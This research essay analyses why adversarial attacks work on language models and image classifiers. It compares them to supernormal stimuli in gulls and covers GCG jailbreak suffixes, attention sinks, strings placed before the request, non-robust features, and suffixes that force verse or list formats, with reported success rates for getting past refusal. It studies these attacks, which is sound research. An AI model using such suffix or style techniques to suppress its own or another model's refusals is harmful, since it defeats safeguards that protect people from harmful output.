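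*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes also tend to become sinks. Weakening these sinks' influence cut attack success by up to 84%. According to the study, the sink tokens slightly change the activations along the refusal direction at each layer, and over many layers these changes add up to suppress refusal. This would link the crowding-out explanation to the fall in refusal that Arditi and colleagues measured. The final refusal value would not show whether any of the sinks' separate contributions was unusually large.

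Attention sinks also complicate the idea of a natural range for attention. The first token of a prompt, punctuation and template tokens all attract heavy attention in ordinary use. If a suffix token does the same, its attention weight may be normal for a first token and abnormal only for a word in the middle of a message. In terms of attention weight, the suffix token would be a mimic, because the head attends to it as if it were a different kind of token.

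A suffix token's contribution could still be exaggerated, because it depends on the token's value vector as well as its attention weight. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, a head can give the sink most of its attention and pass on almost nothing. A suffix token with the same weight but a long value vector would pass on much more. Testing this would mean comparing the attention weights and value vector lengths of suffix tokens with those of ordinary sinks. If only the product of weight and length is abnormal, the suffix combines a normal weight with a normal value vector in a way that ordinary text does not.

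### The gull's two eggs

Baerends's group tested gulls with pairs of dummy eggs, so the two eggs competed for the gull's response. A gull that rolls in a giant egg first still recognizes the smaller one and would retrieve it if it were alone. Similarly, a suffix leaves the request's words intact, and the model refuses the same request without the suffix.

A stimulus that wins a competition is stronger than its rival but not necessarily supernormal. A gull might choose a normal egg over a very small one because the small one is a poor stimulus. The experiments showed that the dummy egg was supernormal only because it also beat real eggs. The dominance score has the same limitation. It is a share, so it rises when the other stretches contribute less, even if the suffix contributes no more.

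If the attacker in the invented case used a different request that contributed only a quarter as much, (−0.25, 0.75), and the suffix and template contributed the same as before, the suffix's dominance would rise from 0.64 to 0.82. The suffix would be no stronger, because its contribution would still be (4, 0). To show exaggeration, one therefore has to measure the length of the suffix's contribution as well as its share, and compare that length with the range found in ordinary prompts.

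Comparing the suffix with other added text partly addresses this problem. When the requests are the same, a difference in dominance is more likely to come from the added text. But different texts can also take different amounts of attention away from the request, so a suffix with 1.5 times the dominance of another text does not necessarily make a contribution 1.5 times as long.

The comparison with birds is also loose because two eggs compete for the same response, retrieval, whereas a request and a suffix pull towards different responses, refusal and compliance. The gull can roll in the second egg afterwards, but the way the model opens its reply largely settles whether it complies. Tinbergen's red wooden egg is a closer comparison because it released two different responses, sitting and pecking. A suffix could lead the model to comply either by strongly promoting compliance or by leaving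 too little support for refusal. It would be a supernormal stimulus for compliance only in the first case, and in the second it might exaggerate only its own prominence.

These possibilities predict different results when an experimenter replaces the suffix's contribution with an equally long one from neutral text. If prominence is what matters, the neutral substitute should also stop the model from refusing. If the suffix provides a signal to comply, the model should still refuse, or give an unhelpful answer without refusing.

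### Strings placed before the request

GCG can also optimize a string that comes before the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared the two positions in five models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. Neither position was consistently better. In Qwen2.5, strings placed before the request succeeded 60% of the time and suffixes 45%, while in Mistral, strings placed before it succeeded 71% of the time and suffixes 94%.

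For successful attacks, the researchers then averaged each layer's attention weights from the tokens of the compliant answer to those of the string, and did the same for the request. With suffixes, the later layers attended more to the string, in line with earlier work. With the string in front, most layers still attended mainly to the request, even though the attack succeeded. Only the earlier layers attended more to the string, and this did not always fully explain the attack's success.

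This is a serious objection to crowding out as a general explanation of adversarial strings. It is less serious for the findings about suffixes, partly because the measurements differ. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions at the closing template tokens, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention weights from the answer, after the model had received or written its compliant opening. Attention at that stage may go to the request simply because the content of the answer depends on it.

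Averaging over tokens can also reverse a comparison of totals. If each of 20 string tokens has a weight of 0.01 and each of 10 request tokens has 0.015, the request has the higher average but the string has the higher total (0.20 against 0.15). Because the measurement leaves out the value vectors, it cannot show whether the string or the request contributed more to the attention output.

The difference between the two positions may also be real, because tokens can't attend to those that come after them. When the string comes first, the request's tokens can attend to it, so it can alter how the model represents the request. The closing template tokens might then attend mostly to the request and take in that altered representation. The request's tokens can't attend to a suffix, so a suffix has to compete with the request for attention from later tokens. This explanation would also fit the early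 attention to the string, since the string would have to alter the request's representation before later layers use it.

Whether an adversarial string works can depend on its position. In Vicuna, strings that GCG had optimized to go before the request succeeded there on 83% of requests. The rate rose to 99% when Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each string after its request and counted a success in either position. So for 16 of the 100 requests, the string failed before the request but worked after it. Unlike a painted egg, whose strength as a stimulus is roughly fixed, the same tokens evidently vary in strength depending on which tokens can attend to them and which compete with them for attention.

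When an adversarial string comes before the request, the closing template tokens may be the wrong place to look for an exaggerated contribution. An experimenter could instead measure the string's dominance at the request's tokens in the early layers, compare it with the dominance of ordinary introductions of the same length, and block the string's influence on those tokens in those layers to see whether the model refuses again.

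## Image classifiers trained on non-robust features

The main rival to the supernormal explanation comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network classifies it as a different object. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the network is responding to patterns that also help it classify ordinary photographs. Researchers had previously treated such images mostly as accidents, caused by the huge number of possible images or by chance patterns in the training data.

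### How a useful feature can be fragile

Take a task with two classes, and let *y* be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all the images. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

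Now let an attacker add a small change δ to each image, picking whichever permitted change makes the feature most misleading. A useful feature is robustly useful if it still points the right way on average:

average of the lowest possible *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can push its usefulness below zero. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, so its usefulness is 0.2. If the attacker can shift it by only 0.05, its usefulness under attack is 0.15, and it is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, its usefulness falls to −0.3, and the feature indicates the wrong animal on average.

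Ordinary training gives a network no reason to avoid fragile features, because any useful feature improves its accuracy.

The definition depends on whether the attacker can reverse the feature, not on where its value ends up. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the case of a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of the pixels. When the attacker can make any change up to a length of ε, the result simplifies to

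usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of ordinary images along the feature's direction. Photographs vary a lot in overall brightness but very little in some fine-grained patterns. If σ is 0.05 for such a pattern, a change of length 0.5 can move the feature by ten standard deviations, far outside its natural range. A feature can therefore be non-robust by definition and still reach an exaggerated value during an attack.

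### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether adversarial changes contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on nothing else. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and went through these steps:

1. They trained a network on the ordinary photographs with their correct labels.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a new class and adjusted the pixels until the network assigned the photograph to that class. A photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the total change had a length of at most 0.5. If spread evenly, this would alter each number by about 0.009.
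3. They replaced the photograph's label with the new class. A picture of a cat might now have the label "deer", which looks like a plain mistake to a person.
4. They trained a second network from scratch on these altered and relabelled photographs.
5. They tested the second network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version they picked the new class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog". They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine groups of animals. These are the accuracies on ordinary test photographs:

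| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the fixed version, every training image labeled "deer" was an altered picture of a cat that no person would call a deer. The second network could learn to recognize real deer only if the alterations contained some pattern that real deer also have. If the alterations had exploited only a quirk of the first network, the second would have learned a pattern that is useless on ordinary photographs.

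The fixed version is the more convincing of the two. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that with random labels, traces of recognizable features can leak into the training data. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. Half the pictures labeled "cat" are cats, at 1.1, and half are dogs, at −0.9. Their average is 0.1, so a network can learn that a high value means "cat". Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. This leakage can't help in the fixed version, because all the pictures labeled "cat" have the robust features of another animal.

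A control experiment confirms that the kind of feature matters. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the fixed version with a first network trained to resist adversarial changes. The second network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on test labels shifted by the same rule, so it had mostly learned the shifted labels, such as "deer" for cats. With the standard first network, it scored 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones.

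Eric Wallace objected that the new labels come from a trained network, so the second network may simply be learning the features the first one learned. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that features pass from one network to the other, and replied that this is their hypothesis. The second network can do well on ordinary photographs only if those features are useful for classifying them. It also did well with a different architecture, so it was not copying the first network's weights.

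The experiment shows that adversarial changes can carry predictive information, but it does not rule out exaggeration, since an exaggerated feature can also be useful on ordinary data. Suppose the changes had pushed a deer-like pattern to three times its highest natural value. A second network trained on these images could learn that more of the pattern means "deer" and then apply that rule to real deer, which have the pattern at its usual strength.

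### Many small shifts

An attack can look exaggerated when measured at one point in a network but not at another. Suppose a network computes a score by adding up 100 weak features, each with a weight of 0.1. On ordinary images, the features vary independently around zero, each with a standard deviation of 1. Because the variances of independent quantities add up, the score has a variance of 100 × 0.1² = 1, and so a standard deviation of 1. About 99.9% of ordinary images score between −3.3 and 3.3.

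An attacker now lowers every feature by 0.5. A feature at 0.3 falls to −0.2, which is still an ordinary value, and all 100 features can stay within their natural ranges. But the score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, so an image that scored 0 now scores −5. Fewer than one in three million ordinary images score that low.

Both explanations are right, as in the earlier example of twenty tokens that each weakly predict a helpful answer. The weak features are at ordinary strength, but the score reaches a value that natural images almost never produce.

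This result depends on the features being independent. If each pair of features has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the score is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 and the standard deviation is 3.3. A score of −5 is then only 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and about one ordinary image in fifteen scores that low. The large sum in Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument may therefore be within its ordinary range, depending on how the features vary together.

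Features that predict the same label are bound to be correlated over a mixed set of images. Suppose that each of the 100 features averages 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, and that they vary independently among cats and among dogs. One feature alone identifies the animal about 58% of the time, but the score identifies it 98% of the time, because it averages 2 for cats and −2 for dogs. What an attack on a cat picture looks like then depends on its size:

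| Each feature lowered by | Average score | Closest natural equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | An ordinary cat |
| 0.4 | −2 | An ordinary dog |
| 0.5 | −3 | A slightly unusual dog |
| 1.0 | −8 | None |

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) analyses a case like the second row, in which an attacker shifts each weak feature by twice its class average. This gives the features the distribution they would have for the wrong class, so the attack is mimicry using non-robust features. In the last row, the attacker uses the same features in the same way, but the score is exaggerated.

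Even in the last row, the extreme score may not be what causes the misclassification. If the network labels every image with a negative score "dog", then raising the score from −8 to −5.3, about the lowest that ordinary dogs reach, does not change the label. The exaggeration matters only if other features count toward "cat". Suppose that recognizable features such as the shape of the ears add 6 to a cat's total. With the weak features at −5.3, the total is 0.7 and the label is still "cat", but lowering them to −8 brings the total to −2 and changes the label to "dog". The attack then needs the unnatural value, as the supernormal explanation requires.

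### Natural values and unnatural ones

Ilyas and colleagues ran another experiment that comes close to producing pure mimics. They started with one training photograph and adjusted its pixels to bring the activations in the network's last hidden layer, which the network uses for its decision, as close as possible to those for a second photograph. They gave the result the second photograph's label. The altered picture still looked more like the first photograph, but its activations were close to those for the second. Overshooting those natural values would have made the match worse.

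A new network trained on such pictures scored 87.7% on ordinary test photographs. Alterations can therefore carry much useful information while keeping that layer's activations close to natural values. The experiment does not cover earlier layers, where the same pictures might still have produced unusual values.

In the relabelling experiment, by contrast, the search optimized for the network's confidence in the wrong class, so it could have pushed features beyond their natural values.

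In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random noise until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. A standard network is often at least 95% confident about ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so the adjusted noise could pass for a class without an unusually high output. The outputs were much higher than normal for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Ordinary pictures typically score about 0.3 for a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25, but the adjusted images scored at least 0.6.

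CLIP's match score can go far beyond its natural range. But Salvatore and colleagues set a target of 0.6 and kept searching until each image reached it, so the result does not show that an ordinary attack needs a score that high.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. The images that a standard network confidently assigned to one CIFAR-10 class varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along only about 10 by the same measure. If the images that a network classifies as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them. If this explanation is right, networks whose classes take up fewer dimensions should be harder to fool, and the researchers found that pattern across 18 networks.

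The geometric account is compatible with non-robust features, since it concerns how many images a network classifies as a cat rather than which patterns it uses to recognize one. But it makes the usefulness of those features seem less central. For CLIP, the images that matched a string of random letters filled about as many dimensions as the images that matched a meaningful caption, although random letters don't describe anything that could be photographed.

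### Attacks without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial images that fail the relabelling test. He suspected that the usual search picks up useful features along the way because it follows the gradient towards the target class. If photographs of planes tend to have a blue background, for example, the search might make a dog's picture bluer. He therefore trained ten more networks on the same task and searched for a change that minimized

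*L*(target network, wrong class) + average of *L*(other networks, correct class)

where *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a network's output fits the given class. A change that uses a generally useful pattern would fool the other ten networks too and raise the second term. The search is left with changes that work only on the target network.

| | Usual search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
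| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the target network almost as often as the usual ones, but a second network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary photographs correctly. It learned to associate cat features with the shifted label, because the altered cat images still contained those features. The attacks evidently exploited quirks in the target network that Nakkiran calls bugs.

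Nakkiran also constructed a task that, he argues, has no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand pixel changes of up to 0.9. But when he trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could reverse its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust early in training, before it memorized the wrong labels.

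Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that removing the bugs would therefore not make networks safe from attack. They added that Nakkiran's result supports a link between useful features and attacks that work on several networks, since a new network learned nothing useful from images that fooled only one network.

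They also argued that the usual attacks contain more than a trace of useful features, because their second network followed the correct labels more often than the shifted ones. Nakkiran's repetition of the experiment partly undercuts this argument. With the usual search, his second network scored 40.4% on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the correct ones. When he limited the total length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, it scored 27.3% on the shifted labels and 33.2% on the correct ones. The features a network learns most readily evidently depend on the details of the attack.

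In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind of attack is. They first repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on relabelled images scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. When the attack was designed not to fool other networks, those scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

They then trained four more copies of a network that an altered image had fooled, each from a different random starting point. If the alteration hardly changed the copies' outputs, they counted the image as a bug. If it changed them about as much as swapping in a real photograph of the other class would, they concluded that the attack had used features of the data. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 3 of 255 brightness steps, 39.6% of the images that fooled the original network had less than a tenth of the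 effect of such a swap on the copies. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps.

The smallest successful changes often exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly use features. This may be because a bug can lie very close to the original photograph, but a useful feature gives the search a clearer direction when larger changes are allowed.

Images made to fool only one network also lose their false label more easily than ordinary adversarial images. Crawford and colleagues altered both kinds with the small rotations, crops and colour changes they had used in training. The ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while the others kept theirs 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

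Some attacks may therefore involve neither exaggeration nor non-robust features. A supernormal egg exaggerates a property that gulls use to recognize real eggs, whereas an attack that relies on a bug exploits an accident in one particular network. If one gull had an equivalent bug, other gulls would presumably ignore the stimulus that exploited it. If a gibberish suffix exploited a bug, training another model on it would teach that model nothing about ordinary text, and a slight rewording might break the attack. Researchers have run language versions of the training test.

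### Features that depend on how a network learns

A feature that helps predict labels may be useless for anything else. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network can learn to recognize a class by a meaningless mark added to the training pictures of that class. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which a feature counts as useful only if networks can learn from it under several training objectives.

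Besides ordinary training on labels, they used three objectives that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches. Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Li and colleagues trained networks in each way on pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on its activations. For each objective, they calculated

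relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the feature / accuracy after training on ordinary pictures

and kept the lowest of the four results as the overall score. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. With training on labels alone, the results of Ilyas and colleagues correspond to 0.854 and 0.823, so the two kinds of feature had looked almost equally useful.

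Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. The evidence for this dependence is good, and they report the same pattern for non-robust features extracted from networks trained without labels. But the evidence doesn't support calling these features unreal. A network trained on them can classify unaltered photographs, so they do predict labels in natural data, unlike a meaningless mark that predicts a label only because someone added it.

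The result shows that a feature's usefulness depends on the training objective as well as the data. Networks trained on different objectives can use different patterns in the same photographs, so an experimenter testing whether an attack uses useful features has to specify what they are useful for. Gorton and Lewis give the network a larger role, suggesting that even the relabelling result could come from superposition.

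Later evidence has also weakened the claim that robust features are enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had built a set of training pictures containing mainly robust features, and a network trained on them in the ordinary way resisted some attacks. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. A network trained to resist attacks classified 61.6% of the attacked pictures correctly, but one with ordinary training on the robust pictures classified only 2.0% correctly. They found that the ordinarily trained network had learned fragile features from the supposedly robust pictures, so removing fragile features from the data doesn't guarantee that a network won't learn new ones.

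### Are these responses errors?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that some predictive patterns may be artefacts, a third category besides real patterns and random noise. Artefacts arise in a regular way from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. The drop is systematic and can be used to calculate the train's speed, but a listener who thinks the horn itself has changed is mistaken.

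One of Buckner's examples is the overshoot that occurs when engineers approximate a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum rises to about 1.18 just after the jump before settling down. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but is misleading about how high the signal goes. He notes that it might help someone timing heartbeats from an electrical recording, but could cause a serious mistake for someone who needs the voltage to set a pacemaker.

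Non-robust features could be similar, because a network transforms an image many times, and some patterns in its later layers may come partly from these transformations. Such a pattern could predict labels well without corresponding to anything in the animal or the photograph that a person could learn to see. But Buckner also takes seriously the possibility that networks detect real patterns that people cannot, just as some birds see colours in each other's feathers that look identical to us.

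*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that the fragile patterns are a mixture. Some look meaningless alone but occur together with patterns that people recognize, and others are artefacts of the dataset, unconnected to anything robust. (These come from how the pictures were collected, whereas Buckner's come from how the network processes them.)

Buckner recommends comparing many networks with different designs and settings to tell artefacts from real patterns, because a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to be a product of any one. Li and colleagues later ran a test of this kind, and non-robust features did badly. This makes the artefact explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it, since a real pattern could also be hard to learn under some objectives.

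Whether a fooled network has made an error depends on what it was responding to. Suppose an attacker adds a real but invisible deer pattern to a picture of a cat. The network has detected the pattern correctly, and in ordinary photographs the pattern is good evidence of a deer. The usual link between the sign and the object has failed, as it did with the gull and the wooden egg. If the pattern is an artefact, the network is treating a by-product of its own processing as a sign of a deer, which works only as long as the two occur together. If the response is a bug, a broken link can't explain the error, because the pattern was never evidence of anything. The developer would count the answer "deer" as an error in all three cases.

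A useful pattern can also mislead a network when there is no attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a standard network and a robust one, trained to resist attacks, on 50,000 unaltered photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The standard network was more accurate overall, at about 76% compared with 70%. But on 2,140 photographs (4.3%), the standard network was wrong and the robust network was right. Zhang and colleagues attribute these mistakes to fragile patterns that point away from the correct label.

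When they removed the finest detail from these photographs, the standard network got 31.8% of them right. Adding that detail to other photographs transferred the mistake in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail misleads the network only in combination with its original picture. Part of the recovery occurs because they selected only photographs the standard network had got wrong, so changing its answers could only raise its score. In line with this, trimming 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group, but others replaced them and the total stayed nearly the same.

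The comparison still shows why a response that is useful on average can be wrong in a particular case. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the cause, then unlike the gull's preference for large eggs, a classifier's fragile features sometimes fail in the same conditions that shaped them.

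## Suffixes and scrambled text that carry usable features

The relabelled-image experiment has a counterpart in language. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan and colleagues rewrote readable instructions as apparent nonsense, fine-tuned models on it, and tested them on ordinary instructions. If models learn nearly as much from the rewritten text as from English, that text must contain something useful for ordinary language.

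### Training on scrambled instructions

The search works like GCG but has a different goal. For a readable text *S*, it looks for a string *x* from which language models can recover *S*. The score is

Σ log *P*(*S* | *x*, *t*)

where *t* is an instruction such as a request to translate *x* into natural language, and the sum runs over two models and several such instructions. The search starts from the words of *S* in random order, with exclamation marks inserted, and then swaps tokens. One sentence about a girl who collected starfish became a string that opens "Each and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly". It still contains every number in the original, among fragments of code.

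Duan and colleagues scrambled the instructions in LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, but left the answers readable. They fine-tuned three base models on the scrambled set and compared them with copies tuned on the readable instructions, which they had shortened because the search could not handle long ones. GPT-4o judged which copy answered ordinary requests better, so a win rate of 50% means a tie. The other columns give scores on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers.

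| Base model | Win rate of scrambled over readable | Readable | Scrambled | No instructions | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.78% | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.13% | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Llama-3-70B | 52.22% | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

The "no instructions" column is the control. Llama-3-8B scored 0.516 there after training on the answers alone, because it had already learned most of what the test covers before fine-tuning. Readable instructions added 0.041 and scrambled ones added 0.031. For Llama-3-70B, the gains were 0.129 and 0.117. Scrambled instructions therefore provided most of the benefit of readable ones, but that benefit was modest in the smaller models.

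The method worked less well on mathematics. Models tuned on scrambled word problems did not match those tuned on readable ones, perhaps because the problems were too long for the search. They were better at new scrambled problems, however, solving 31.8% of them, compared with 20.6% for models tuned on readable problems. Scrambled text evidently has regularities that models do not learn from ordinary English.

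### What the scrambling leaves in place

In the stricter image experiment, no picture visibly matched its new label, but the scrambled instructions still contain many of the original words, which fit the answer. When Duan and colleagues barred the original words from the search, the results were much worse.

They also deleted each token in turn and measured how far the model's final state moved. Deleting tokens from the original text usually moved it further than deleting other tokens, and the researchers conclude that models filter out the noise and recover the meaning from what remains. The question that follows a scrambled passage helps models recover its meaning. As models processed the question, their representation of the passage moved closer to that of the readable version.

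Familiar words explain only part of the effect. The search started from the same words in random order, which models understood poorly. On questions about invented companies and people, the two models used in the search answered 93% correctly from readable text, 48% from the shuffled words and 90% from the finished string. The search must have added something, perhaps by putting some words back in a helpful order or by inserting cues such as "Algebra", which does not occur in the starfish sentence but suggests a mathematics problem.

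In another comparison, Duan and colleagues kept only the most influential 70% of a problem's tokens and inserted random ones among them. Llama-3-70B solved 28% of these problems and 75% of the scrambled ones. But in the example they give, the shortened starfish problem is missing the number 14 and can't be solved without it. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about what the extra tokens contribute.

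### Comprehension of damaged text

Whether any of this involves non-robust features depends partly on how models process ordinary prompts. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) found that unintelligible prompts can replace many readable ones and elicit similar behaviour. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a variant of GCG to find 208 such prompts, each ten tokens long, that each made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They then deleted, replaced and shuffled the tokens.

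The last token mattered most, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. Some earlier tokens were keywords, which only related words could replace. Others were fillers that had to be there but could be almost anything. The model ignored the remaining tokens. In one prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The model evidently used the word's ordinary meaning, despite the gibberish around it.

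Natural prompts gave similar results. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete about 61% of the tokens in these prompts on average without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. Shuffling the tokens ruined both kinds of prompt, so token order matters too. The researchers compare the models' simplified processing of prompts with the superficial patterns that image classifiers rely on.

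*Unnatural language processing* (2023), however, reports that machine-generated prompts activate qualitatively different units from human-written ones at all levels of the network. Two prompts can therefore have the same effect while activating different units.

The results of Duan and colleagues mostly reflect ordinary comprehension, since swapping one city for another, though a small edit, changes the meaning for people too. In the image work, by contrast, changes that people would not notice could reverse a non-robust feature. The tokens that the search added are better candidates for non-robust features. To test them, an experimenter could take texts about cooking, add tokens until a classifier labels them "astronomy", and train a new classifier on these texts with that label. If the new classifier then recognized ordinary texts about astronomy, the added tokens would have carried a useful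 pattern that people cannot see.

A jailbreak suffix has to change how the model responds to a harmful request that is already stated in plain language, whereas a scrambled instruction has to convey the request itself.

### Verse and numbered points

Some suffixes change the form of the answer. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied suffixes that make a model answer in verse or in numbered points. In Llama 2, a small chat model from 2023, the text suffix for verse imposed its style on the answers to 88.4% of unrelated harmless requests, and the one for numbered points did so for 87.0%. On harmful requests, the verse suffix never got past refusal, while the numbered-points suffix did 67.8% of the time.

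The contrast was even sharper for suffixes made of vectors, lists of numbers that take the place of the model's usual token representations and need not match any real token. Both vector suffixes imposed their style on more than 96% of harmless requests, but their success rates on harmful requests were 3.8% for verse and 99.4% for numbered points.

To see how much each suffix influenced the model, Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of its final state, the list of numbers from which it computes the first token of its answer. Let *H_p* be the final state for the request alone, *H_s* for the suffix alone, and *H_ps* for the two together. The correlation between two such lists is

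*r*(*X*, *Y*) = cov(*X*, *Y*) / (σ*_X* σ*_Y*)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. It is 1 if the numbers in the two lists rise and fall exactly in step, and near 0 if they are unrelated. A high *r*(*H_p*, *H_ps*) means that the suffix barely changed the pattern that the request produces by itself. These are the results for harmful requests in Llama 2, using vector suffixes except in the first and third rows:

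| Suffix | Correlation with the request's state | Correlation with the suffix's state |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Verse | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| GCG suffixes, each made for one request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Numbered points | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The verse suffix carried its style even though the request still had more influence on the final state. With the numbered-points suffix, the suffix had more influence than the request, and the model did not refuse. Carrying a feature was therefore not enough to get past refusal, and the strength of the suffix's influence seems to have made the difference. The dominance score measures something similar, but the correlations used here compare whole states and do not add up to 1.

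The correlations have weaknesses as evidence, however. Any three lists with correlations of 0.95 and 0.54 must satisfy

*r*(*H_p*, *H_s*) ≥ 0.95 × 0.54 − √((1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.54²)) ≈ 0.25

so the verse suffix's state already resembled the request's state somewhat before the two were combined. Part of the 0.54 may reflect this resemblance and not the suffix's influence.

The comparison is also somewhat circular. If a model refuses a request both with and without a suffix, both answers probably begin with the same word, which alone should make its final states similar. The 0.95 may therefore partly reflect the refusal itself.

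The most important limitation for the supernormal explanation is that correlation, like cosine similarity, ignores scale. The correlations can show which input determined the pattern, but not whether any value exceeded its natural range.

### Is it the strength or the style?

It is hard to separate the strength of a suffix from the kind of answer it elicits when there are only two styles to compare. Instructions are often written as numbered points, so a model that begins its answer with "1." may already be close to complying, while a model answering in verse could easily refuse. If so, the numbered-points suffix worked because of its style, and its control of the final state was a consequence.

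Some other results from Zhao and colleagues support this explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless answers in each style and then gave it harmful requests without a suffix. It answered 72.7% of them after training on numbered points and 4.9% after training on verse, a difference that suffix strength cannot explain.

Llama 3 showed the same contrast as Llama 2, but in Mistral and Vicuna, which refuse less reliably, the vector suffix for verse also succeeded about 90% of the time. This may be because a suffix has to outweigh the model's tendency to refuse, which would be easier when that tendency is weaker. The result also shows that verse is not harmless in general.

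A suffix also doesn't need to produce a recognizable style to get past refusal. Another suffix in Llama 2, derived from harmful examples, produced storytelling in only 28.6% of answers to harmless requests but got past refusal 93.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues note that suffixes may also carry non-robust features, which produce no style a person would recognize.

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, tested more styles and newer models, using plain wording instead of optimized suffixes. They took 2,134 harmful requests from existing tests and removed any wording about the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 answered more of the original requests than of the stripped ones. They then added six styles to 50 harmful requests. On average, the share of requests that models answered rose by 1.5 percentage points when the request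 asked for a list, 10.2 when it asked for a poem, and 28.7 when it asked for Shakespearean English.

This reverses the order that Zhao and colleagues found. If numbered points were inherently hard to combine with refusal, a plain request for a list should have had a large effect. The small effect suggests that the optimized suffix did more than specify a format, which favours the explanation based on strength. But the comparison is indirect, because the 1.5 points are an average over many models and the suffix result comes from Llama 2.

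For each of the newer models, Xiao and colleagues subtracted the average attention to the harmful part of the request from the average attention to the style words. Models with a larger difference tended to be more affected by style, but the rank correlation was only 0.456, so most of the variation between models has other causes. Neither a model's size nor its release date reliably predicted the effect.

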